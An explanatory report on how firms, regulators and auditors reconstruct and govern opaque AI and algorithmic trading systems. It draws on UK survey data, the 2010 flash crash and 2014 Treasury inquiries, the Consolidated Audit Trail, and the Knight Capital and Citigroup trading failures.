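# Auditing and governing AI systems that deploying firms cannot fully explain

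## What it means that a firm cannot explain its own system

This report covers how firms, regulators and outside examiners audit and govern AI systems that nobody involved can fully explain. The systems include trading programs, software that sets prices, models that score loan applicants, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some freedom to choose the steps. A system is *opaque* to a party that cannot explain its behaviour, so a model may be opaque to the bank that uses it and much less so to the company that built it.

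Four roles recur in this subject. The *developer* builds or trains a system. The *deployer* puts it to use, and may be the same firm. An *auditor* assesses the system or the firm against stated criteria; a third-party auditor is independent of both developer and deployer. The *regulator* writes or enforces the rules that bind the deployer and sometimes the developer.

Some of the best figures on how well deployers understand their systems come from surveys of British financial firms, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run every two or three years. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, mainly because they bought models from outside, and 34% reported a complete understanding. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports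 that in the next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years before. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), adds that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these outside systems, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' security assurances. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because only about a hundred firms completed the full 2026 survey and all of them assessed themselves. They probably overstate how well firms understand their systems, since firms that reported a complete understanding did not have to demonstrate it.

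### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguished three sources of opacity that people tend to lump together as the "black box": secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and form of learned models. These sources call for different remedies, and one may have no full remedy.

The simplest reason is secrecy, where someone could explain the system, or at least describe it, but chooses not to. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine the two usual excuses, that disclosure would give away trade secrets and that applicants would use the information to game the system. They argue that developers and deployers act, to varying degrees, as agents of the public, and that agents with interests of their own can use secrecy to hide bias, inefficiency or lack of effort. A regulator should therefore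 not take either excuse at face value. Disclosure also doesn't have to mean publishing everything, since applicants, competitors and the general public want different information and use it differently.

A system can also be opaque because the people inspecting its code lack the skill to read it. Hiring or training people helps only up to a point, because even an expert with access to every file cannot follow what the thousands or billions of interacting numbers in a learned model jointly do. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep neural network's output to particular combinations of inputs. The developers of the largest models cannot fully explain them either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*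 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), written as OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, the leading companies still do not know exactly how their models think.

Cofone and Strandburg think that commentators often overstate how much of the problem comes from models that are inherently inscrutable. A developer can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model, including the characteristics of its training data, its main design parameters and its error rates for different groups. The British survey gives their view some support, since firms mostly blamed bought-in models, and what a firm can learn about those depends first on its contract with the supplier and only then on the mathematics. But error rates only measure how often a model is wrong, and even full disclosure of a large network would not necessarily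 explain to an applicant why it decided against her.

### What someone can read from the code

In a trading program written by hand, one line might make the program buy 500 shares when the price falls 2% below its ten-minute average, and another might stop it once it holds 10,000. A competent reader can work out the program's behaviour from those lines, perhaps slowly, and can often find the colleague who chose the 2%. A trained model has code too, but the code is generic. It adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's outputs fit past data, and then combines those weights with each new input. The firm relies on patterns in the weights that nobody wrote. According to *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), programmers label these patterns in whatever way seems useful without really knowing how they came about. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled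 Systems* (2026) adds that people may not even know which parts of the result they put in directly, which parts follow logically from what they put in, and which parts come from the statistics of the training data. These problems are not limited to neural networks. Gradient boosting, the most common type of model in the Bank of England's 2024 survey at 32% of uses, typically adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees. Anyone can read one tree, but reading all of them gives little sense of their combined result.

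An AI agent usually consists of ordinary code wrapped around a trained language model. The code gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a search function or an order-entry system. When the model's output requests a tool, the code carries out the request and feeds back the result, repeating this until the task ends. An examiner can learn from this code which tools the agent can reach, what limits apply and which steps need a person's approval. Within those limits, the agent's behaviour depends on the model's weights, the wording of its instructions, the text the tools return and chance, because a language model generates each next word by a random draw among likely candidates. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the output may therefore vary even when the input is the same. An agent that trades on the news could buy in one run and sell in the next with the same code and instructions.

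### Three questions a firm may be unable to answer

When a firm says it cannot explain its system, the admission is incomplete until the firm specifies what it cannot explain. It may not know why the system produced a particular output, such as a refusal or an order to sell, or it may not know why the model behaves as it does across all cases. Specialists call an explanation of a single output *local* and an explanation of the whole model *global*. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that customers mostly need local explanations, while developers, regulators and validators (people who test a model independently of those who built it) mostly need global ones. A firm can have one kind without the other. A lender may know that income and payment history carry the most weight over all its applicants and still not know why the model marked down one applicant with a good income and a clean history.

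The question of how a model behaves in general also raises the question of how it came to behave that way. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses *prediction opacity* for our failure to understand what a network has learned, and *learning opacity* for our failure to understand how it learned it. The paper connects learning opacity with feedback, sensitivity to context, and sensitive dependence on initial conditions, which are three properties of complex systems in nature. As an example of sensitive dependence, a supplier could retrain a credit model on the same data from slightly different starting values, and a few applicants would get a different decision although nothing about them had changed.

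A firm may also be unable to explain a result that many systems produced by acting on one another and that none of their owners intended. It could understand its own program perfectly and still have no answer, because the cause lies partly in other firms' programs. 凤凰网, relaying the Financial Times, describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs that never communicated could still drift into manipulating prices by responding repeatedly to one another's moves. Programs that buy and sell on similar signals can also amplify a market swing. With AI agents, this problem has mostly yet to arise. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms in the full 2026 survey had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use them within the coming year for a task such as executing trades or initiating payments. Older trading programs, however,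 have interacted at scale for many years, and US regulators had to work out how those interactions contributed to the stock-market crash of May 2010.

### One loan and five parties

Suppose a lender buys a credit model that the supplier runs on its own servers. The lender sends in an applicant's details, gets back a score of 583, and refuses her because the lender's cut-off is 600.

The supplier knows the training data, the weights and the results of its own tests, and it can trace the score of 583 through every step of the arithmetic. Unless the lender tells it, it does not know where the lender set the cut-off or how often staff override it, and it may not know whether this lender's customers resemble the people in the training data. The lender knows all of that. It also learns in time which borrowers repay, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has only *black-box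 access* to the model, which means it can send inputs and see outputs. It can invent a thousand applicants and see how the scores change, but the supplier may well decline to explain how the model works or how it was trained. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that this reluctance also hinders independent validation where a regulator requires it.

An auditor hired by the lender can see only what the lender sees, unless the supplier agrees to show more or a law compels it to. Only the supplier can grant *white-box access*, the ability to inspect a model's internal values. A regulator can demand the lender's records and, unlike the lender or its auditor, can compare the lender with others that use the same model. But it cannot get information from the lender that the lender never had. In the United States, the regulator's powers may be even weaker. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the federal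 telecommunications agency NTIA, cites the policy researcher Alex Engler's view that many agencies lack the authority to make firms retain data, code and models, the authority to subpoena them, or the technical ability to audit them.

The applicant knows the least about the model, but she may be the only one who knows a decisive fact, for instance that she paid off the debt on her file two years ago. If nobody tells her that the debt affected the decision, she has no reason to mention that she paid it.

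All three of Burrell's sources of opacity may keep the applicant from understanding the model. The lender's main obstacle is secrecy, perhaps along with some lack of skill. Only for the supplier is the model's learned form the sole obstacle. So a lender that calls its credit model a black box may be describing a limit of science or merely a gap in its purchase contract, and an auditor would want to find out which.

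### Reconstruction, explanation, justification

*Reconstruction* means establishing from records what a system did and in what order. If the lender has the details it sent about the refused applicant, the version of the model, the score, the cut-off and the time of the refusal letter, it can reconstruct the decision completely. *Explanation* means establishing why the system did it, such as why the score was 583 and not 610. *Justification* means showing that the decision was acceptable by some standard, such as the law or sound lending practice.

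A firm can reconstruct a decision without being able to explain it, because recording an event takes much less than understanding it. The lender only has to store the model's input and output. The supplier can rerun the model and print every intermediate sum, but the printout is only a longer reconstruction. It is complete and correct, yet it contains no reason that a loan officer could give the applicant. With language models, reconstruction can fail too if the deployer did not save the output, since a second run may give a different one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Switzerland's financial regulator has warned of AI results that people cannot understand, explain or reproduce, and so cannot critically assess.

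Explaining a decision is also different from justifying it. If the supplier found that the score fell because of the applicant's postcode, and that the postcode was a proxy for her ethnicity, the lender could explain the score but not justify it. Whether a lender can justify a score it cannot explain is more contentious. It might show that its model predicts default well and errs equally often for every group, and argue that this justifies using the model even if no one can explain a given score. That is a reasonable defence of using the model as a general policy, but it is less clear whether it is enough for an applicant whom the model scored wrongly.

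### Duties that assume somebody can explain

Forty years ago, a loan officer who refused an application could give her reasons when a manager, a court or the applicant asked. Those reasons might have been poor, or not her real ones, but there was a person to question. Lawmakers and supervisors wrote many of their rules with such a person in mind, including duties to give applicants reasons. They likewise expected people at a firm to understand its models. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, held in 2001 that a black box gives no confidence in the credit ratings it produces if the bank's own staff do not understand it well. US guidance from 2011 called on business units that use a model to question its assumptions when the outputs did not seem to make sense, and many national guidelines call on directors to understand their firm's models well enough to challenge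 them.

These duties now fall on firms that may be unable to perform them. Firms' internal arrangements often make matters worse, and the difficulty of explaining neural networks does not excuse these failures. Most firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey named three or more people or bodies as accountable for their AI. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the FCA's first detailed paper on AI in financial services had found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. According to DIGIT, 94% of firms in that month's survey had a firm-wide AI policy or set of principles, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

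Regulators cannot waive the duty to explain. If they did, a firm with something to hide would have a reason to buy the least intelligible model on the market. Cofone and Strandburg describe this strategic use of opacity. A strict ban on unexplained models may not be right either, because some of them predict better than models that people can follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue for letting firms trade some explainability for better performance if they have adequate safeguards. They also point out that current rules demand the most explanation where firms are least able to give it, because supervisors ask for more frequent and intensive checks on riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain, in a high-risk use, is likely to get a high risk rating.

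## How regulators reconstructed two market-wide crashes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered most of the loss in little more than half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, about 9% below its opening level. The inquiry that followed is a good test of how much investigators can learn by reconstructing a crash, because conditions were about as favourable as they get. People had written most of the trading programs by hand, and two federal agencies could demand records from almost everyone involved.

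### Five months of work on half an hour of trading

Two agencies investigated because the crash affected both futures and shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises shares. The most important future was the E-Mini, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each E-Mini contract represented about $55,000 of shares that day, and all E-Minis traded on one exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

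Schapiro and Gensler (2010), in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, noted that their staffs had published a first account within twelve days. That account, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came with a warning that staff still had to collect and check data that could change the findings. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, about 250 firms had traded E-Minis between 2 and 3 pm, and staff were concentrating on the ten largest holders on each side of the market. One firm already stood out because it sold but did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a list of the inquiry's publications, dates the final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, to 30 September.

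Much of the delay came from the share market. CME's records showed which account stood behind every E-Mini trade, but shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, and nobody held a combined record. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a consultation paper, describes the tools of the time. The main one was the "electronic blue sheet", a standard request to brokers that returned only completed trades, not changed or cancelled orders. Other systems recorded orders for parts of the market. To follow one order across venues, staff had to merge files in different formats, some of which had no common field for matching. Staff also interviewed trading firms, since no file showed why a firm had stopped trading.

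### The sequence that staff found

Traders were already nervous that day about Greece's debts, and by early afternoon there were far fewer offers to buy E-Minis than in the morning. At 2:32 a large investor began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Staff did not name the investor, but the press soon identified it as the fund manager Waddell & Reed. The investor used a program whose main setting was to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale would last.

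The first buyers included fast trading firms, which use programs to buy and sell within seconds and seldom hold much for long. By 2:41 they held a net of roughly 3,300 contracts, and then they began selling too. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Other traders, who seek to profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the share market.

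By 2:45 few buyers remained except the fast firms, which were now mostly trading with each other in what staff compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of all volume, but increased their combined holding by only about 200.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price steadied, then rose. The investor's program kept selling during the recovery until 2:51.

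The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and people then had to decide whether to trust the data and resume trading. With so few real offers left, some orders were filled at "stub quotes", prices far from the market that market makers post only because the rules require them to quote something. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, sold for a cent, and other shares sold for $100,000. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade at a price 60% or more away from the 2:40 level, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Trades closer to that level stood, so a small investor who had sold at 59% below it had to bear the loss.

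### How a volume target can feed on itself

Each minute, the program sold 9% as many contracts as the market had traded in the minute before, so 10,000 contracts traded led it to sell 900. Traders use such rules because high volume usually means many people are willing to buy, which lets a seller go faster without pushing the price down. On 6 May, much of the volume came from fast firms passing the same contracts around, so the program sped up although there were few new buyers. It sold 75,000 contracts in 19 minutes, or nearly 4,000 a minute, which at 9% implies that the market was trading about 44,000 a minute.

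The program's own sales also counted towards the volume that set its next sales. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that trading unconnected with the program stays at *B* contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading in all, counting the sale itself and every resale. Volume in minute *t* is then

*V*(*t*) = *B* + 0.09 × *k* × *V*(*t* − 1)

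Volume settles at *B* / (1 − 0.09*k*) as long as 0.09*k* is below 1. With *B* at 10,000 contracts a minute, volume settles at about 11,000 if nobody resells (*k* = 1), and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, volume settles near 18,200 and the program sells about 1,640. At ten times, volume reaches 100,000 and the program sells 9,000. Once *k* passes 11.1, volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts or somebody halts trading.

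In the real market, frightened investors were also selling for their own reasons, and the model cannot show how much of the fall was due to feedback. But it shows how a rule that takes seconds to read may produce very different results depending on what other firms' programs do.

### The argument over the cause

CME objected as soon as the final report appeared. It argued that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-Minis traded that day, that the order was a legitimate hedge, and that the program had sold more than half of the contracts while the market was rising. The 1.3% figure is a weak argument, because buyers who were active in the morning were no help at 2:41. The point about the rising market is stronger, and it is consistent with the staff's own figure of about 35,000 contracts sold by 2:45. The same program with the same setting sold more contracts during the recovery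 than during the fall, so the setting cannot have been sufficient to cause a crash.

Staff had not exactly claimed that it was. They described a large, fast sale in a market already short of buyers. They also noted that the same investor had once made a sale of similar size, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and that selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, read the report in the statement *Crash Cart* as showing no single culprit.

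A second dispute concerned the fast traders. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used CME's confidential records of E-Mini transactions from 3 to 6 May, covering about 15,000 accounts. They sorted the accounts by how they traded and compared the day of the crash with the three days before it. When prices fell on 6 May, the fastest traders traded as they had before, keeping their holdings small and selling quickly when these grew, which made matters worse. This fits the staff's account, but it is not quite an independent check, since Kirilenko worked at the CFTC and outsiders could not obtain the data to repeat the analysis.

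In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in west London, with 22 criminal counts. They accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. On 6 May 2010 his software had kept about $200 million of sell orders in the E-Mini market, moving them some 19,000 times so that nobody would fill them. The CFTC, whose staff had not mentioned him in 2010, now held him partly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. Records of completed trades, like those that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, omit orders cancelled before they are filled.

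Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, so no trial tested whether he had helped cause the crash. There are good reasons to doubt that he did, since he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash and had switched the software off shortly before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), thought it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. They found the 2010 explanation consistent with the data and built a simulation in which a large sale in a thin market produced a crash without spoofing.

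By then hardly anyone disputed the sequence of events. The parties disagreed about what would have happened without the big order, without the fast traders or without Sarao. Records cover only what did happen, so researchers had to compare that day with others or run simulations, and both methods depend on assumptions that a critic can reject.

### The Treasury market in 2014

The next large inquiry had more data but reached a less definite conclusion. On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds, known as Treasuries, jumped and fell back within minutes. Traders usually quote these bonds by their yield, the annual return to a buyer, which falls when the price rises, so the price jump looks like a crash on a chart of yields.

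Five agencies, including the CFTC and the SEC, took nine months to produce the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues set out the timing in *Joint Staff Report*, a slide presentation of the findings. Yields fell after slightly disappointing retail sales figures at 8:30 am. Then, with no apparent news, they plunged and recovered within twelve minutes, starting at 9:33. The yield on the ten-year bond dropped by about 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the first half of those twelve minutes and rose by the same amount in the second. According to the law firm Proskauer, it moved over a range of 37 basis points during the day and closed only 6 below where it had opened.

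The U.S. Department of the Treasury said in its announcement that staff had used non-public data from the futures market and the cash market, where traders exchange the bonds themselves. These data let them follow prices, volumes and types of trader minute by minute. Staff found that the quantity on offer near the going price had shrunk before the window opened, that volume then reached record levels, and that fast trading firms accounted for more than half of it. They also found an unusual number of trades in which one firm was both buyer and seller, which can happen when two of a firm's programs trade with each other. Staff thought several such developments had probably contributed, but Proskauer quotes them as saying that their analysis "did not reveal a clear, single cause".

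Missing data may explain some of the gap. Staff could see trades on the electronic platforms where dealers and fast firms traded with each other, but they had much less data on trades between dealers and their customers. Brokers only began reporting Treasury trades to a central system in 2017. Still, the missing records may not have been the main problem. Both the 2010 and 2014 inquiries found thin supply and heavy fast trading, but only the 2010 inquiry found one huge order from one seller. Investigators in 2010 may have produced a clearer story partly because they could build it around that order. An event that arises from many programs reacting to each other may have no single cause that better records could reveal.

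### A record of every order

The SEC responded to the problem of scattered share records with the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of every order in American shares and listed options. The 2010 crash became the standard argument for the CAT, but the SEC proposed it on 26 May that year, before the crash inquiry had reached its findings. The SEC adopted the rule, Rule 613, in 2012 and approved the industry's plan for the system in 2016. The exchanges declared the CAT complete in July 2024.

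A broker that receives an order reports it to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) with an identifier. Everyone who handles the order afterwards does the same for each routing, change, cancellation or trade. The operator links these reports under a single number, so an investigator can follow the order from the customer's broker to its end. Another code identifies the customer, so investigators can gather one person's trading across several brokers. Because the CAT includes cancelled orders, investigators now use it to look for spoofing, according to the SEC.

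The CAT would have saved staff much of their work on shares in 2010. But it does not cover futures or Treasuries, so it would not include the sale of 75,000 E-Minis, Sarao's orders or the events of October 2014. An investigator would still have to combine it with records from CME, as staff did with older records in 2010.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has cost far more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was $248 million. Higher volume explains part of the overrun. The 2016 plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the CAT took in 154 trillion in 2024. The operators have since cut the 2025 budget to $188 million, according to the National Law Review, and the SEC gives the 2026 budget as about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

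Brokers and exchanges have objected to paying for the CAT and to having little control over it. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by SIFMA, the main trade association of American securities firms, blames insular decisions and cost overruns on flaws in funding and governance. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that a federal court struck down the funding plan in July 2025, in a suit by the trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group, but suspended its ruling so the SEC could redo the economic analysis. Opponents filed a new challenge to the funding in March 2026, and a separate class action disputes whether the SEC had the authority to require the CAT at all.

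Other critics object to the government holding a file on every investor's trades. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, quotes the head of the American Securities Association, who called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC has largely given way on this point. In January 2026 it ended the collection of names, addresses and birth years, and allowed the operators to delete those they already held. An investigator can still see that one customer placed a series of orders, but has to ask the broker who the customer is. This slows an inquiry, but that seems a modest drawback given that the change removes the data a thief would most want.

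Cutting storage costs could do more harm to inquiries. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that amendments approved in March 2026 shortened how long the operators must keep data. Prosecutors charged Sarao nearly five years after the crash, and could do so only because the old order messages still existed.

The industry still runs and pays for the CAT, but on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the CAT itself, with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting much the same data. Randall writes that the plan would remove more than $100 million in annual costs, but that figure may include earlier cuts, since the 2026 budget was already $92 million below the first budget for 2025. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists SIFMA, Citadel and several exchanges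 among the supporters of public funding, and gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. In an August letter quoted by FTF News, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said he expected the transition to last until late 2027.

### Algorithm codes and accurate clocks

European rules require more detail in each order record. Under MiFID II, which took effect in January 2018, the record must identify the person or program within the firm that made the investment decision, and the person or program that decided how to carry it out. The firm enters a personal identifier for a person and an algorithm identifier for a program. It must give each set of code or trading strategy its own identifier, use that identifier consistently, and never reassign it. An investigator can therefore find all the orders that one program placed on a given day, even if the firm ran forty programs at once. In the American inquiry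 of 2010, staff could see which account had traded, but one account may contain orders from several programs and a person.

Both systems also regulate clocks, because records from two firms are of little use for establishing the order of events if the firms' clocks disagree. The European standards require the fastest traders to stay within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of universal time, other users of trading programs within one millisecond, and people trading by voice within one second. The American standard for brokers is looser. The SEC's November proposal, as Legis1 describes it, would allow most clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds, and those used only for manual orders by up to one second. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years.

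An investigator may be unable to tell from time stamps which of two brokers' programs reacted to the other. If one broker's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and another's runs 50 milliseconds slow, an event at the first can carry a later time than an event at the second that actually happened almost a tenth of a second afterwards. A radio signal takes about four milliseconds to travel from Chicago, where E-Minis trade, to the New Jersey data centres where most shares trade, so prices could pass back and forth a dozen times within that margin of error. Exchanges keep more accurate time than brokers, which helps with events on the exchanges themselves.

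European firms have had to pay for precise time signals and for staff to monitor them, but they complain more about having to report the same trade several times under different laws. In 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, began asking how to simplify transaction reporting. The duties remain in force, and a 2024 amendment extended the clock requirement to more kinds of firm, including those that publish trade data.

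### What order records show about a program's reasons

Order records are most useful for ruling out explanations. Time stamps from the 2010 crash showed that E-Minis had fallen heavily before Procter & Gamble shares did. This ruled out a theory, popular in the first hours after the crash, that blamed a typing error in an order to sell Procter & Gamble shares. Order-level records can also show how a program responded to each event. Someone with the E-Mini data could compare the investor's sales with the previous minute's volume, find a ratio close to 9%, and see that the sales continued while the price fell by 5%.

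The records cannot establish that the program ignored price altogether. They would look the same if it had been instructed to stop once the price had fallen by 20%, because the price never fell that far while it was selling. To rule out such an instruction, staff needed to see the program's settings or talk to the people who had chosen them. Similarly, the data show that some firms' orders disappeared at 2:45, but not why. Staff learned from interviews that automatic limits had paused the firms' systems, and that people then hesitated because they distrusted the prices.

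Intent is even harder to establish from trading records. Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, because they adjust their offers whenever prices move, so 19,000 changes to an order do not by themselves prove fraud. Much of the evidence of Sarao's intent came from his dealings with the people who adapted his software. He had asked them for functions that would keep his orders from being filled.

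In all these cases somebody had chosen a setting or requested a feature, and investigators could read it or ask about it. A trading program that has learned its behaviour from past data may have no such setting. A European algorithm code would help an investigator find the right program, but it identifies a strategy or a body of software and does not show which weights were in use at 2:41 that afternoon. Whether that version of the model and its inputs were saved depends on the firm's own logs. If they were, the investigator could run the model again with a lower price or a higher volume and see whether it still sold. This would answer some questions about what one program would have done, but it would not show how other firms' programs would have responded.

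## Trading failures inside one firm and the controls regulators require

Failures that start inside one firm are easier to investigate because that firm has the code, settings, emails and staff. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software update. Citigroup's London broker sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in 2022. Regulators reconstructed both events in detail, but they penalised the firms for inadequate controls, which they could have done without explaining either program.

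### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other venues. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight updated the router in late July 2012 for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to open on 1 August.

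Knight meant the update to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A yes-or-no flag on an order had once activated Power Peg, and Knight reused it to activate the new function. This was safe only on servers that had the new code. The router ran on eight servers, but a technician copied the new code to only seven. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

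The old code was also broken. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router sends out orders for 100 at a time. A counter should stop the router after the tenth purchase. In 2005 Knight had moved that counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so on the eighth server nothing stopped the orders. On 1 August, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

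Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the monitoring screen did not display it. If Knight's unwanted positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million within the first second.

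Staff then searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The payment was less than 3% of what the error had cost the firm. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

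### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on an outside data feed that was down. The software used −1 in place of the missing price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

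A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms, states that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all at once. A last window showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

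The FCA traced what happened to the 349 stock orders in the basket:

| What happened | Stock orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The selling algorithm spread its orders over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, 14 minutes after entering it. By then an index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

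Nobody monitoring the trades had alerted the trader. The team that usually watched them was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. The covering team was calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market had dropped. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

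The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member advised the PRA on the case.

### Judging the controls instead of the program

The regulators were judging the firms' controls, so both firms were in breach even on days when nothing went wrong. The SEC found Knight in breach from July 2011, a year before the faulty update. The Prudential Regulation Authority dated Citigroup's breaches from April 2018, four years before the basket.

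The rules require a firm's controls to be suitable or "reasonably designed", so a firm can violate them even if its program works as expected, as Citigroup's selling algorithm did. The SEC could still have brought most of its case against Knight if the firm's router had been a neural network that nobody could explain. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, had no automatic limit on the whole firm's exposure, and had not told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system.

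Some findings depended on knowing the cause. The SEC could say that a second technician might have spotted the missed server, or that a test in 2005 might have revealed the disabled counter, only because people could read the code. With a learned model, a regulator could probably show that a firm should have contained the failure, but would find it harder to show that the firm should have foreseen it.

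Both firms had warnings before their accidents, which weakens any defence that the missing controls were obvious only in hindsight. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the total value of a basket from 2013, but London never got one. The Prudential Regulation Authority had also repeatedly criticised the London firm's trading controls. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one desk kept quoting prices from test data after a weekend exercise. Knight then fixed little beyond that fault.

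### Limits that apply before an order leaves

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The European Union's counterpart is RTS 6, a technical standard under MiFID II that Britain kept after leaving the EU. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends to a venue. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must also switch it off until a named member of staff switches it back on.

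Limits on single orders would not have been enough in either case. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, an ordinary size. The Citigroup orders that got past the hard blocks averaged about $670 million, well under the limit of $2 billion per stock. A limit on the total would have caught both. The FCA concluded that a basket limit like New York's $4 billion limit would have cancelled every order.

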